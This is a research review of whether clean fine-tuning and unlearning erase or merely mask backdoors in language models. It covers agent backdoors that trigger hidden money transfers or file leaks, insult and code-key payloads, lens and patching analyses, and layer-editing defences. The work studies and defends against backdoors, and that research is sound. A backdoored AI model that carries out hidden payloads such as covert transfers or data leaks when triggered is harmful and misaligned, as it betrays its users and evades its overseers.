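Removing B probably affects A because the two share later steps. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used the same plant-and-remove procedure on backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. They averaged the change each trigger caused in the activations at each layer, then compared the averages. In the early layers, the similarity varied with the kind of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, the average changes for triggers of the same kind, such as two random strings, had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers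 of different kinds, such as a string and a writing style, the similarities were still 0.6 to 0.8.

Those backdoors all had the same payload, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may explain some of the similarity. The payloads in the agent experiments differed, but the transcripts shared a pattern in which the model announces the trigger and then carries out a "hardcoded task". Phase 3 may have weakened this second step, whichever trigger led to it.

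The sharing is incomplete, however. Huang and colleagues also planted two to four backdoors together and then trained one away directly. This brought the others below 5 per cent ASR in 52 of 60 cases. Removing the IP-address backdoor was least effective at clearing the rest. In one model, a money transfer triggered by French still succeeded every time.

### The J-lens readings

For the lens readings, A was a money transfer triggered by an IP address in a certain range, and B was a file leak triggered by formal language. Huang and colleagues read the state at the line break just before the agent's first visible words and listed the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer.

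When the poisoned agent is given the trigger address, it announces the trigger and transfers the money. Trigger-related tokens dominate layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network.

When the poisoned model is given an ordinary address, the agent does the user's task. But trigger-related tokens remain prominent until the final layer, which shifts the model towards the benign answer.

*Cleaned model, trigger address.* After phases 2 and 3, the agent does the user's task even though A's trigger is present. Benign tokens dominate through the final layers, but some trigger-related tokens remain in the top ten.

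The tokens in the poisoned model are evidence more of trigger recognition than of the payload. The agent is about to write "Trigger subnet detected!", and the last few layers of a J-lens reading tend to show the next token whatever the model is doing. The money transfer comes later in the text, so the figure cannot show whether the cleaned model still computes it.

The second panel shows that the poisoned model had the same kind of late switch before anyone tried to remove the backdoor, so the third panel alone is weak evidence that cleaning masked a backdoor that still runs underneath. A conditional backdoor has to stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and this one seems to do so through late gating, in which the upper layers prepare the triggered response and the final layer determines whether it is used. It is therefore normal in this model for a trigger signal to be visible in the upper layers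 and absent from the output.

If anything, the readings fit weakening or rewriting better than a pure late override. A pure late override should leave trigger-related tokens about as strong in the cleaned model as in the poisoned one until close to the output. Instead, benign tokens had already taken over in the cleaned model's upper layers, and the remaining trigger signal seems weaker than in the poisoned model on an ordinary address.

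Other backdoors also leave traces on ordinary inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues could detect theirs by comparing the output probabilities of the backdoored and base models on text without the trigger. The traces largely disappeared when the attacker added a training penalty for differing from the base model on clean inputs. The amount of trigger signal on ordinary prompts depends on how the attacker trained the model, so the late gating in the poisoned agent may not be typical.

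### Late fading caused by a prompt

Even without a backdoor, a change of prompt alone can make a model's middle layers favour one answer and its last layers another. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small base models eight labelled examples followed by a description to classify, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight labels were "cat", the models answered "cat" for dogs too. With these labels, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly every dog at layers 9 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, but for none of them by layer 14. With balanced labels, "dog" also led at layers 9 to 11 and then stayed ahead for 49 per cent of the dogs.

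The weights were identical in both conditions, so the prompt must have caused the difference. Liu confirmed this by patching activations from the balanced prompt into the all-"cat" prompt. Patching five layers recovered 89 per cent of the gap in the probability of "dog". In another model, Pythia-1B, patching the attention outputs of three layers recovered 98 per cent.

Liu interprets the pattern as a correct answer that later layers overwrite. This interpretation is less certain, because the lens scores covered only dogs. Layers 9 to 11 would also score 100 per cent if they favoured the word "dog" for any animal. That explanation is more plausible because the balanced prompt's final accuracy was about the same as guessing. The result still works as a control, because nobody had cleaned the model.

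*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides a cleaner example. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The most informative cases are those where the model was strongly inclined to give the forbidden word (a probability of at least 0.8) but obeyed the instruction. In these cases, the word's logit-lens probability peaked around layer 25 (layers run from 0 to 27), then fell to 0.22 at the output. The probability reached 0.93 without the instruction, and it kept rising to 0.86 when the model disobeyed.

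In the cases where the model had obeyed, replacing its activations at layers 20 to 27 with those from the run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. The same patch in early layers had no effect. A late override does seem to occur here, but an instruction in the prompt triggers it and the weights stay the same.

Attributing late fading to cleaning requires the backdoored model's reading on an ordinary prompt as well as a comparison of the cleaned and backdoored models on triggered prompts. If the cleaned model's signal on triggered prompts resembles that ordinary-prompt reading, the fading may come from the gate already present in the backdoored model, and the cleaned model may be failing to recognize the trigger.

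### How the lens was fitted and what the cleaning data contained

Even this comparison would be hard to make with the published readings, because Huang and colleagues fitted the lens on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and cleaning data, depending on the checkpoint, instead of on ordinary text. Many of these examples lead straight to the recognition phrase, which could bias the lens towards trigger-related tokens even when the input is ordinary. The late gating in the second panel may therefore be partly an artefact. If each checkpoint had its own lens, as the varying numbers suggest, some of the difference between the poisoned and cleaned models could also come from the lens.

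In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how the texts used to fit a J-lens affect its output. They fitted lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied both to the same internal states. In Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens differed on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 per cent. In Qwen3.5-9B, for a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, both lenses produced the word for London, each in the language of its fitting texts. Nobody has run this test on backdoor data, where the effect could be smaller or larger.

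Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a safer protocol on the same model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where they tested whether Qwen3-8B internally rejects false statements. They fitted one lens on the original model, using a small set of texts unrelated to the task, and applied it to every fine-tuned version. They then counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers across all generated tokens, and compared the counts with those for true statements and for prompts with no statement. The same approach would work for the agent, counting words from the payload instead.

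Huang and colleagues did not patch the remaining trigger signal, so we don't know whether it affects the output. Running the two-way test on their poisoned and cleaned checkpoints could show whether the cleaned model's lower layers still compute what the model needs to make the money transfer.

The removal also differs from clean fine-tuning. Phases 2 and 3 contained none of A's triggers, but they trained the model to detect a trigger, obey a planted instruction and then stop obeying it. Ordinary data would exercise those steps far less. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on benign transcripts alone, but they started from the original Qwen3-8B, which had no backdoor. The same benign training on a model that contains A would show how many of the 56 erasures needed B.

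## Which layers must change to break a backdoor

Huang and colleagues retrained whole models, so their results don't show which layers had to change for a payload to disappear. Other researchers have altered chosen layers of backdoored models and measured whether the payload survived, which shows where a backdoor is vulnerable. Clean fine-tuning may not damage the same places, because it changes every layer at once and its data contain no trigger.

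### A clean update below the backdoor

Khilar broke some backdoors by changing only layers that the attack had not touched. The model was SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers. Khilar froze layers 0 to 12 during the poisoned fine-tuning, so the attack changed weights only in layers 13 to 31. Khilar then took the weight changes in layers 0 to 12 of a separate model trained on clean data and added them to the same layers of the backdoored model. One control used random noise of the same size, and another added the clean weight changes to only six layers.

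| Added to the lower layers | Number of layers | Backdoors destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean update from another model | 13 | 4 of 8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 13 | 0 of 8 |
| Clean update from another model | 6 | 0 of 4 |

"Destroyed" is too strong for most of the four. The eight grafted models had an average ASR of 0.77, so even if the four survivors all had an ASR of 1.00, the other four averaged at least about 0.54. One of those four fell to 0.00, so the remaining three averaged at least about 0.7.

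The eight models also amount to only about four independent cases. They used four trigger phrases with two random seeds each, and both seeds gave the same result for each phrase, with two phrases failing and two surviving. If grafts and noise were equally harmful, two phrases would fail under the graft alone about one time in four.

Khilar's explanation is that a coherent update disturbs the states that the upper layers read, while noise of equal size does not. Geometry makes this plausible. Suppose the upper layers detect the trigger along one direction in a space of 900 dimensions. A random change of length 1 shifts the state along that direction by only about 1/√900, or 0.03. A real update changes the state in the few directions that the model uses, so it is more likely to shift it along the trigger direction. Its effects can also add up across layers. Thirteen shifts of length 1 in the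 same direction total 13, while 13 in random directions total only about √13, or 3.6.

The grafted models fit none of the three hypotheses neatly. No late layer cancels the payload, and the weights that compute it are unchanged. Yet the two-way test, with the cut after layer 12, would give the pattern for rewriting, in which the backdoored upper layers produce the payload with the original lower layers but not with the grafted ones. The upper layers can still compute the payload but no longer receive the states they learned to use. Subtracting the graft would restore the backdoor exactly.

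In clean fine-tuning, the upper layers train together with the lower layers and can adapt to changes in them on ordinary prompts. The data doesn't train the upper layers to adapt on triggered prompts, so a similar mismatch could develop on those. The graft shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often clean fine-tuning causes it.

### A payload spread over many layers

Khilar's attack had 19 layers available. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested how many layers a backdoor needs. They poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, through fine-tuning. One trigger was the word "BadMagic" and one payload was the insult "You are stupid!" They then restored selected modules to their weights from before the attack.

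| Modules restored to their old weights | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| All attention modules | Survived |
| All MLPs | Disappeared |
| MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Survived |
| MLPs in 12 or more consecutive layers | Disappeared |
| MLPs in 4 to 6 consecutive layers, and attention | Disappeared |

Moving the MLP updates to different layers also left the backdoor working. Li and Kim conclude that many MLPs store the link between trigger and payload redundantly, that any one of them can activate it, and that attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

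The claim that any one layer is enough conflicts with their own threshold. After they restored 12 MLPs, the payload disappeared even though the other 20 still had their poisoned updates. The layers' contributions seem to add up. Suppose each poisoned MLP contributes 1 unit of support for the payload, and the payload appears when the total exceeds 20.5 (invented numbers). Restoring 11 MLPs leaves 21 units and the backdoor survives, while restoring 12 leaves 20 and it disappears. Suppose also that undoing the attention updates reduces each MLP's contribution to 0.75. With all 32 MLPs still poisoned, the total is 24, so the payload still appears. Restoring five of them lowers the total to 20.25, and the payload disappears.

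This sum reproduces every row of the table, and no layer in it holds a complete spare copy of the backdoor. The model just has about 50% more support for the payload than it needs. Li and Kim reported only whether the backdoor survived each of these checks, so it's unclear whether the payload weakened gradually before it disappeared.

The backdoor is spread across layers but occupies only a small part of each one. To remove a backdoor, Li and Kim planted six new ones in the suspicious model, each with its own trigger and payload, and trained a clean counterpart for each. They scored every MLP channel by how much and how consistently it differed between the backdoored and clean versions across the six pairs. They then reset the highest-scoring channels in each layer and fine-tuned on 200 clean examples. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, resetting 1 per cent of the channels lowered the ASR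 from 59 to 6 per cent, and resetting 3 per cent lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Fine-tuning without the reset left it at 60 per cent.

Li and Kim interpret the selected channels as a shared "signature" of backdoors, but the consistency score contributed little. On a refusal backdoor, choosing channels by the size of the difference alone left an ASR of 10.3 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent using both scores and 77 per cent using consistency alone. The signature also transferred poorly between payloads. Channels selected on the insult backdoor worked on other triggers for the insult, but they lowered the refusal backdoor's ASR only from 99 to 84 per cent.

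MLPs do not carry the whole payload in every model. In Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels was not enough to break the backdoor, and Li and Kim had to reset attention heads too. The insult backdoor's attack success rate was 53 per cent with two heads included and 8 per cent with eight.

### Sparing the early layers

If a backdoor's signal builds up through the network, an edit might be able to stop it partway. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, did this without any training, for a defender who already knows the trigger. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over triggered and over ordinary responses and took the difference. They removed the part of it that pointed along the ordinary average and scaled the rest to length 1, which gave a backdoor direction b. They then edited the matrices W through which the attention module and the MLP write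 to the residual stream. In its simplest form the edit is

W′ = W − b bᵀW.

Because b has unit length, bᵀW′ = 0 and the edited layer can no longer write along b. The full method also protects four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because b overlaps with them. On the insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by 14 points without this protection and by about 6 points with it.

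Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 by default, counting from 1. Averaged over six backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 99.5 to 1.7 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1 to 5.0 per cent in Qwen3-4B. They also tried other ranges for the "BadMagic" insult in Gemma, which has 34 layers.

| Layers edited | ASR | Payload without the trigger | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 3% | 0.21% |
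| 1–22 | 0% | 1% | 3.45% |
| 1–34 | 0% | 1% | 4.05% |

Editing the early layers reduces general ability and adds very little, if anything, to the removal of the backdoor. The last 3 per cent that these edits seem to remove may not come from the backdoor. The scoring counts any response that contains a listed phrase, including "Negative" and "I do not feel comfortable", and the edited model produced such responses equally often without the trigger.

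When layers 1 to 22 were edited, the unchanged last 12 layers couldn't rebuild the payload without its signal. When layers 12 to 34 were edited, the payload still failed, even though the first 11 layers could still detect the trigger. The two ranges share only layers 12 to 22, so these may matter most. Editing those 11 layers alone could test this. Both edits stop the signal from accumulating and add no component that detects the payload and cancels it, so the payload can disappear without a late override.

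Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, let the weights determine which layers to spare. Their method needs no trigger, but it does need the base model from before the attack. They simulated many attacks, subtracted a clean fine-tune's weights from each backdoored model's weights, and averaged the differences into a prototype. For each layer of a suspicious model, they then measured how closely its weight update w pointed in the same direction as the prototype p:

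s_ℓ = |cos(w_ℓ, p_ℓ)|.

The score was fairly stable in the lowest layers and then rose sharply. Chen and colleagues call the layer where it rose sharply the boundary, and they do not change the layers below it. From the boundary upwards, they split each weight update into independent components and shrink those that align most with the prototype.

In the 32-layer Llama3-8B, the boundary was at layer 4 for emotion classification and layer 6 for sentiment classification. The attack, which split its trigger between two parts of the prompt, succeeded 100 per cent of the time on both tasks. Editing the layers above the boundary reduced this to 6.3 and 4.4 per cent respectively. When Chen and colleagues moved the boundary deeper, the model kept more of its accuracy but also more of the backdoor. So the layers just above the boundary carry part of the backdoor, even though they come well before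 the middle of the network.

This need not contradict the Gemma result, where 11 early layers could stay as they were, because the two edits act on different things. Chen and colleagues reduce the attack's weight changes, which begin in early layers. Kim and colleagues block the signal such changes produce, which can be done in later layers. The models and attacks also differ, so the layer numbers don't transfer from one study to the other.

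Chen and colleagues found the best balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy when they shrank the selected components by 90 to 100 per cent. A backdoor may survive a smaller reduction because the combined contributions of its components exceed what it needs to work.

Chen and colleagues, like Li and Kim, found the backdoor signal mostly in the MLPs. For the split-trigger attack, alignment with the prototype was higher than in a clean model by 0.107 in the MLPs and by only 0.004 in the attention modules. For BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly, the differences were 1.65 in the MLPs and 1.59 in the attention modules. The concentration in MLPs may therefore depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

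### When removing one backdoor weakens another

Spread-out backdoors may share some of the same mechanisms, which would explain why Huang and colleagues could often suppress several by training one away. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using eight backdoors in each of six base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads were a switch to French or German, positive or negative text, the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and text in upper or lower case. The researchers inserted the backdoors through 50 steps of further pretraining on web text, except for the French and German backdoors that Gaperon already had.

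To remove one backdoor, they trained for 20 more steps on web text in which 1 per cent of the documents contained its trigger, followed by the original continuation. With 1,024 documents per batch, that makes about 205 triggered documents. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the ASR of every backdoor unchanged.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training away the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but training away "MY NAME IS BOB" left French nearly intact. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, so the effect is not limited to backdoors planted by a short burst of training. In every model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an ASR near 100 per cent after other kinds of backdoor were removed.

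Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how similarly two removals change the model. For each attention head and MLP c, they measured how far its activation on triggered prompts had moved during a removal, averaged over prompts. This gives a profile d(c) for the whole model. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares the profiles of two removals i and j:

CASD = Σ_c |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|.

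The comparison profile came from directly training away the same backdoor. The average rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The relationship appeared to have a threshold, with ASR staying high as the distance shrank, then falling sharply once the distance was small enough. A signal that has to exceed a fixed margin would behave the same way.

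The correlation is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. Once a model stops answering the French trigger in French, its heads and MLPs are probably contributing to an English output, as they are after a direct removal. The profiles could therefore match because the payload is gone, regardless of what removed it. CASD also measures the size of each component's shift but not its direction, so two opposite shifts of the same size would count as identical.

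All eight triggers have the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore sequences of three odd words. In that case, the models would have lost trigger recognition but kept the rest of the payload's computation. This can't fully explain the results, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. A larger margin would also explain their survival, because a model that always has to write the same sentence can become almost certain of it.

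### Whether redundancy protects a backdoor from clean training

Additive contributions across layers may explain why a little clean training often has no effect. If clean fine-tuning shrank every layer's contribution by 10 per cent, the total in the example would fall from 32 to 28.8, still above 20.5. The payload would disappear only after a reduction of about 36 per cent. The same reduction in only a few layers would lower the total even less. Because of this redundancy, a backdoor can weaken for some time before the ASR falls.

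But redundancy alone does not explain the failures, because small updates in the right direction do break these backdoors. Bouger and colleagues' removal runs used the same number of steps and learning rate as their control, but replaced 1 per cent of the documents with triggered ones. The removal runs eliminated several backdoors, while the control eliminated none.

A baseline in Kim and colleagues' study separates the two explanations more clearly. They inserted the known trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the models on these with the correct answers. This cut the ASR of all eight insult and refusal backdoors, four in each model, to 1 per cent or less. The four backdoors that inserted a secret key into code kept an ASR of 84 to 92 per cent. The key appears only when the user asks for code, but the 100 prompts came from a set of general instructions. The models had already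 learned to answer triggered requests of that kind normally, so there was presumably almost nothing for the training to correct. Even data that contain the trigger can leave a backdoor intact if they don't elicit the payload, and clean data elicit it even less.

The graft shows a third way for a backdoor to fail, in which a clean update disturbs the input to the payload's computation without opposing the payload. The damage depended on the trigger phrase, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger would find the damage hard to predict.

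A late override becomes less likely as the payload spreads across more of the network. In Li and Kim's model, MLPs throughout the network support the payload, so a block near the output would have to cancel the sum of their contributions. The edits that succeeded here all interrupted or shrank the signal, but people chose those edits, and training may break the backdoor in a different way.

Khilar's method could test this directly. An experimenter would fine-tune a backdoored model on trigger-free data, split the resulting weight update into lower, middle and upper thirds, and add each third separately to the original backdoored model. If the upper third alone stopped the payload, the case for a late override would be much stronger. If each third lowered the payload's margin a little and only all three together stopped it, clean fine-tuning would have weakened the backdoor across the whole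 network.

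## Facts that fine-tuning stops a model from stating

The experiments closest to this test concern facts instead of payloads. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, for instance because they are private, copyrighted or dangerous. Unlearning research has produced the most developed patching evidence on whether training hides a computation or erases it, mainly because the researchers choose the facts. They know which question to ask and which tokens to look for, and they can invent facts that appear nowhere else. TOFU, a common benchmark, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. A model trained without the data on some of these authors has no information about them, so it shows what complete erasure would look like.

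Unlike clean fine-tuning, unlearning trains the model directly on the facts to be removed. These facts make up the forget set, and the developer usually also has a retain set of data on which the model should stay the same. Most methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers at every step. In the Peru example, the developer would train on "Quartz ledger:" prompts with Quito marked as wrong, which can teach a late override much more easily than trigger-free data can. Unlearning studies can show what a hidden computation looks like and how to test for one, but not how often clean fine-tuning produces one.

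### Restoring one component at a time

The claim that unlearning acts mostly in the final layers goes back to Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They treated each MLP as a memory whose output is

M = f(W_K x) W_V = m W_V.

The rows of W_V are value vectors, fixed directions that each promote certain tokens. The coefficients m, which depend on the input x, set how much of each value vector the MLP adds. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients that scale them, or the information that attention brings in.

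Hong and colleagues took LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 32 layers each, and made each one unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They used two methods. Gradient Difference raises the loss on texts about the concept while holding the model's behaviour on other texts steady, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a different response. They then put one kind of component back to its original state, usually in five consecutive layers at a time, and compared the next 30 tokens' logits with the original model's. Their score is

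KRS = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration),

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original logits. A score of 1 means that the restored model matches the original, and 0 means that the restoration changed nothing.

| Restored in the unlearned model | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, at any depth | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, other components held fixed | Up to about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
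| MLP coefficients in the last three layers, other components held fixed | 0.8 or above |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

The last row is better evidence that the value vectors are intact, because there the unlearned model used its own value vectors and still came close to the original logits. The first row alone would not show this, because a restored value vector still goes unused if the coefficients stay wrong.

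However, the coefficients were computed by the original model's intact lower layers. By the last three layers they may already encode the answer, so restoring them could supply the fact from outside the unlearned model. Of the two hybrids in the two-way test, Hong and colleagues ran only the one that feeds the original model's signal into the unlearned model. The result shows that the last MLPs carry most of the difference between the two models' outputs. It doesn't show that the unlearned model's own lower layers still produce the fact, or that training changed the weights of the last three layers.

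As training lowered the models' scores on questions about the concept, their answers to unrelated questions also drifted from the original answers. Late MLPs contribute to every answer, so a change there is hard to confine to one topic.

### Recovering facts that the retraining data did not contain

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) built on this account in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* and called the modified layers "cover layers", since they mask knowledge that the other layers keep. Their evidence that the knowledge survives comes from a retraining attack, in which they fine-tuned unlearned models on one part of the forget set and tested them on another. One data set consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which cannot be inferred from one another.

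An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 99.3 per cent of the birthday questions correctly before unlearning. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, reduced this to 23.5 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 87.2 per cent. The retraining could not have taught the model the tested dates, so most of them must have survived in the weights.

This design addresses the concern in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model and then count it as recovered.

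As a remedy, Guo and colleagues put a block of layers from the unlearned model back into the original model, froze everything else and continued unlearning on that block alone, so that no other layer could learn to mask the block's contents. The resulting model scored 36.9 per cent on the birthdays, and retraining raised this only to 43.9 per cent. The method's weakness is that its score before retraining was higher than the one gradient ascent had produced.

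### The Unlearning Depth Score

Testing whether an unlearned model still computes an answer requires the other hybrid, which feeds that model's intermediate states into the original model's upper layers. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) of Lee and colleagues applies this test at every layer, using three models: the full model, which learned the facts; the retain model, which never saw them; and the unlearned model.

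The experimenter gives the full model the question and the correct beginning of the answer, and records the log-probability s_t of each of the T tokens that state the fact. At layer ℓ, the experimenter then replaces the residual stream at the positions that predict those tokens, first with the retain model's states and then with the unlearned model's. Each replacement lowers the average log-probability by some amount:

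Δ1_ℓ = (1/T) Σ_t (s_t − s_t with the retain model's state),

Δ2_ℓ = (1/T) Σ_t (s_t − s_t with the unlearned model's state).

Only layers with Δ1_ℓ above 0.05 count. For these, the erasure ratio is

r_ℓ = Δ2_ℓ / Δ1_ℓ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

and the score for one fact is the weighted average

UDS = Σ_ℓ Δ1_ℓ r_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ1_ℓ.

The model's overall score, again from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased), is the average over facts.

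Take a three-layer model with invented numbers, in which the full model gives the answer a log-probability of −0.1.

| Layer patched | Log-probability, retain state | Δ1 | Log-probability, unlearned state | Δ2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.01 | Not counted |
| 2 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The score is (1.0 × 0.1 + 3.0 × 0.5) / (1.0 + 3.0) = 0.4.

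Layer 3 contributes most to the score because its Δ1 is largest. Patching the last layer leaves only the readout to run, so that layer's ratio just measures how much of the answer the unlearned model has lost at the output. Suppose a pure late override left layers 1 and 2 untouched and cancelled the answer completely in layer 3. The ratio would be 0 for layers 1 and 2 and 1 for layer 3, and the score would be 0.75, even though the first two layers worked as before. The last layer counts for less in a deeper model, but the overall score still doesn't separate an override from weakening.

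The ratios at each layer can distinguish overriding, weakening and rewriting. An override should keep the ratios near 0 until they jump near the final layer. Weakening should give intermediate ratios throughout, and rewriting should give ratios near 1 from the first relevant layer.

### Results on 150 unlearned models

Lee and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods with varying settings to a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters, producing 150 models, and compared UDS with 19 other measures. Their test of faithfulness used 60 further models, half of which had learned the facts normally and half of which had never seen them. UDS separated the halves with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best measure based on outputs alone and 0.927 for a score built in the same way from the logit lens. This was an easy version of the problem because none of the 60 models had hidden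 knowledge.

Lee and colleagues used the 150 unlearned models to test how stable the scores were. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and, separately, retrained the models on the forget set for one epoch, measuring how much each score changed. UDS and the lens score were about equally stable under rounding (0.968 and 0.959, where 1 is best), but UDS was more stable under retraining (0.900 against 0.812).

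The average gap between the two measures is small, but it can be large for a single fact. One model was trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. Lee and colleagues examined its knowledge that a fictitious author writes "historical fiction".

| Layer | Erasure ratio, logit lens | Erasure ratio, patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
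| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Overall score | 0.801 | 0.209 |

The fact appeared to have vanished from the middle layers when read with the lens, but the model's last layer had lost only a quarter as much as the retain model's. Once the prompt contained the start of the answer, each token of "historical fiction" kept on average about 65 per cent of its original probability, compared with 18 per cent in the retain model. Lee and colleagues explain the lens reading by arguing that training had moved the internal states away from the directions that the unembedding matrix reads, while the full model's upper layers could still decode them.

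In the unclipped results, the lens reading of the answer at layers 7 and 13 fell more than two and a half times as far as it did in the retain model. A reading well below that of a model that never learned the fact suggests that something other than the fact has changed. A similar change could partly explain why the trigger signal is weaker in the lens readings of Huang and colleagues' cleaned agent.

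The eight methods differed widely in depth. The scores below are for each method's best setting on conventional measures. Lee and colleagues set the boundary between models that know the facts and models that don't at 0.77.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match the original outputs with the answer's logits lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer an invented alternative answer | 0.816 |
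| SimNPO | Avoid the answer, with a penalty scaled by its length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Push internal states towards a random direction | 0.667 |
| NPO | Avoid the answer, relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Raise the loss on the answer | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Six of the eight fall below the boundary. Most of the scores are far from both 0 and 1, so "partial damage" describes these settings better than pure hiding or pure erasure. Other measurements also point to incomplete removal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore forgotten representations with sparse autoencoders and found that most approximate unlearning methods left them recoverable in the intermediate layers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that small changes near the logits can ruin a model's test scores while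 its internal features stay intact, though it also identified a case where forgetting seemed irreversible but did not wreck the model.

Within one IdkNLL model, the average score was 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and therefore reaches deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a book title. The test format is a simpler possible explanation. For a yes-or-no question, the tested token is the first word of the reply, where training taught the model to write "I don't know". For a name, the test first supplies words such as "The author's full name is", so the tested token comes after the point where the model learned to decline. A backdoor payload that has stopped appearing could likewise be suppressed only at its first token. An experimenter could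 check this by supplying the payload's opening words.

UDS needs a retain model, but the second stage alone ranked the 150 models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994). A backdoor researcher without a poison-free reference could therefore compare cleaned models with one another, but could not tell how close any of them is to full erasure.

### When the receiving model already knows the answer

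UDS patches states into a model that knows the fact, so a successful patch may not prove that the patched state contained it. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to two older patching methods. If the receiving model already knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle, its upper layers may supply "Seattle" even if the patched state didn't contain it.

A related problem affects tools that use one language model to describe another's internal states in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested such tools by fine-tuning the described model on facts that the describing model didn't know. The descriptions tended to be right only when the describing model could have worked out the answer from the input text.

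The first stage of UDS is a partial safeguard because it excludes layers where the full model can complete the fact even with the retain model's states patched in. But models can lack a fact in different ways. In one of Kim, Shen and colleagues' examples, the correct name is Hina Ameen, and a model that never learned it confidently answers Anaya Jehangir. A state that pushes towards a wrong name makes the right one less likely. If an unlearned state favours no name at all, the full model might still retrieve the right one from the question, whose positions the patch does not cover. Δ2 would then be small, and the unlearned state would seem to hold the fact when it did not.

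Kim, Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by patching states into a different model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and trained an "oracle" on everything except 5 per cent of its authors. For each token of the answers about those excluded authors, they ran the oracle and replaced only its state at the last position with the full model's state from the same layer. The oracle alone predicted 61 per cent of the tokens, presumably because many are ordinary words that follow from the sentence. With the full model's state, it predicted all of them.

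A graft at the very last layer would succeed almost by definition, since only the readout remains, so the informative result is how early the graft starts to work. Kim, Shen and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as the earliest layer from which the graft succeeds at that layer and every later one. The model is still forming the answer before this boundary, but from there on, even a model that never learned the fact can turn the state into the right word.

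The boundary varied widely from token to token, so no single layer separates storing a fact from stating it. When Kim, Shen and colleagues applied their unlearning loss at the same layer for every fact, a layer close to the second-to-last worked best, probably because a deep layer covers the boundaries of more facts. Applying the loss at each fact's own boundary worked better still. Applying it before the boundary made forgetting less effective, and they suggest that later layers could then rebuild the answer. Later layers could also rebuild a backdoor payload after clean fine-tuning damages its early steps.

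They graded forgetting by how closely a model's preferences between right and wrong answers matched the oracle's, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Their method scored 0.89 and NPO scored 0.24. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cut their method's score to 0.30, so forgetting can be fragile even when training targets how the model forms an answer.

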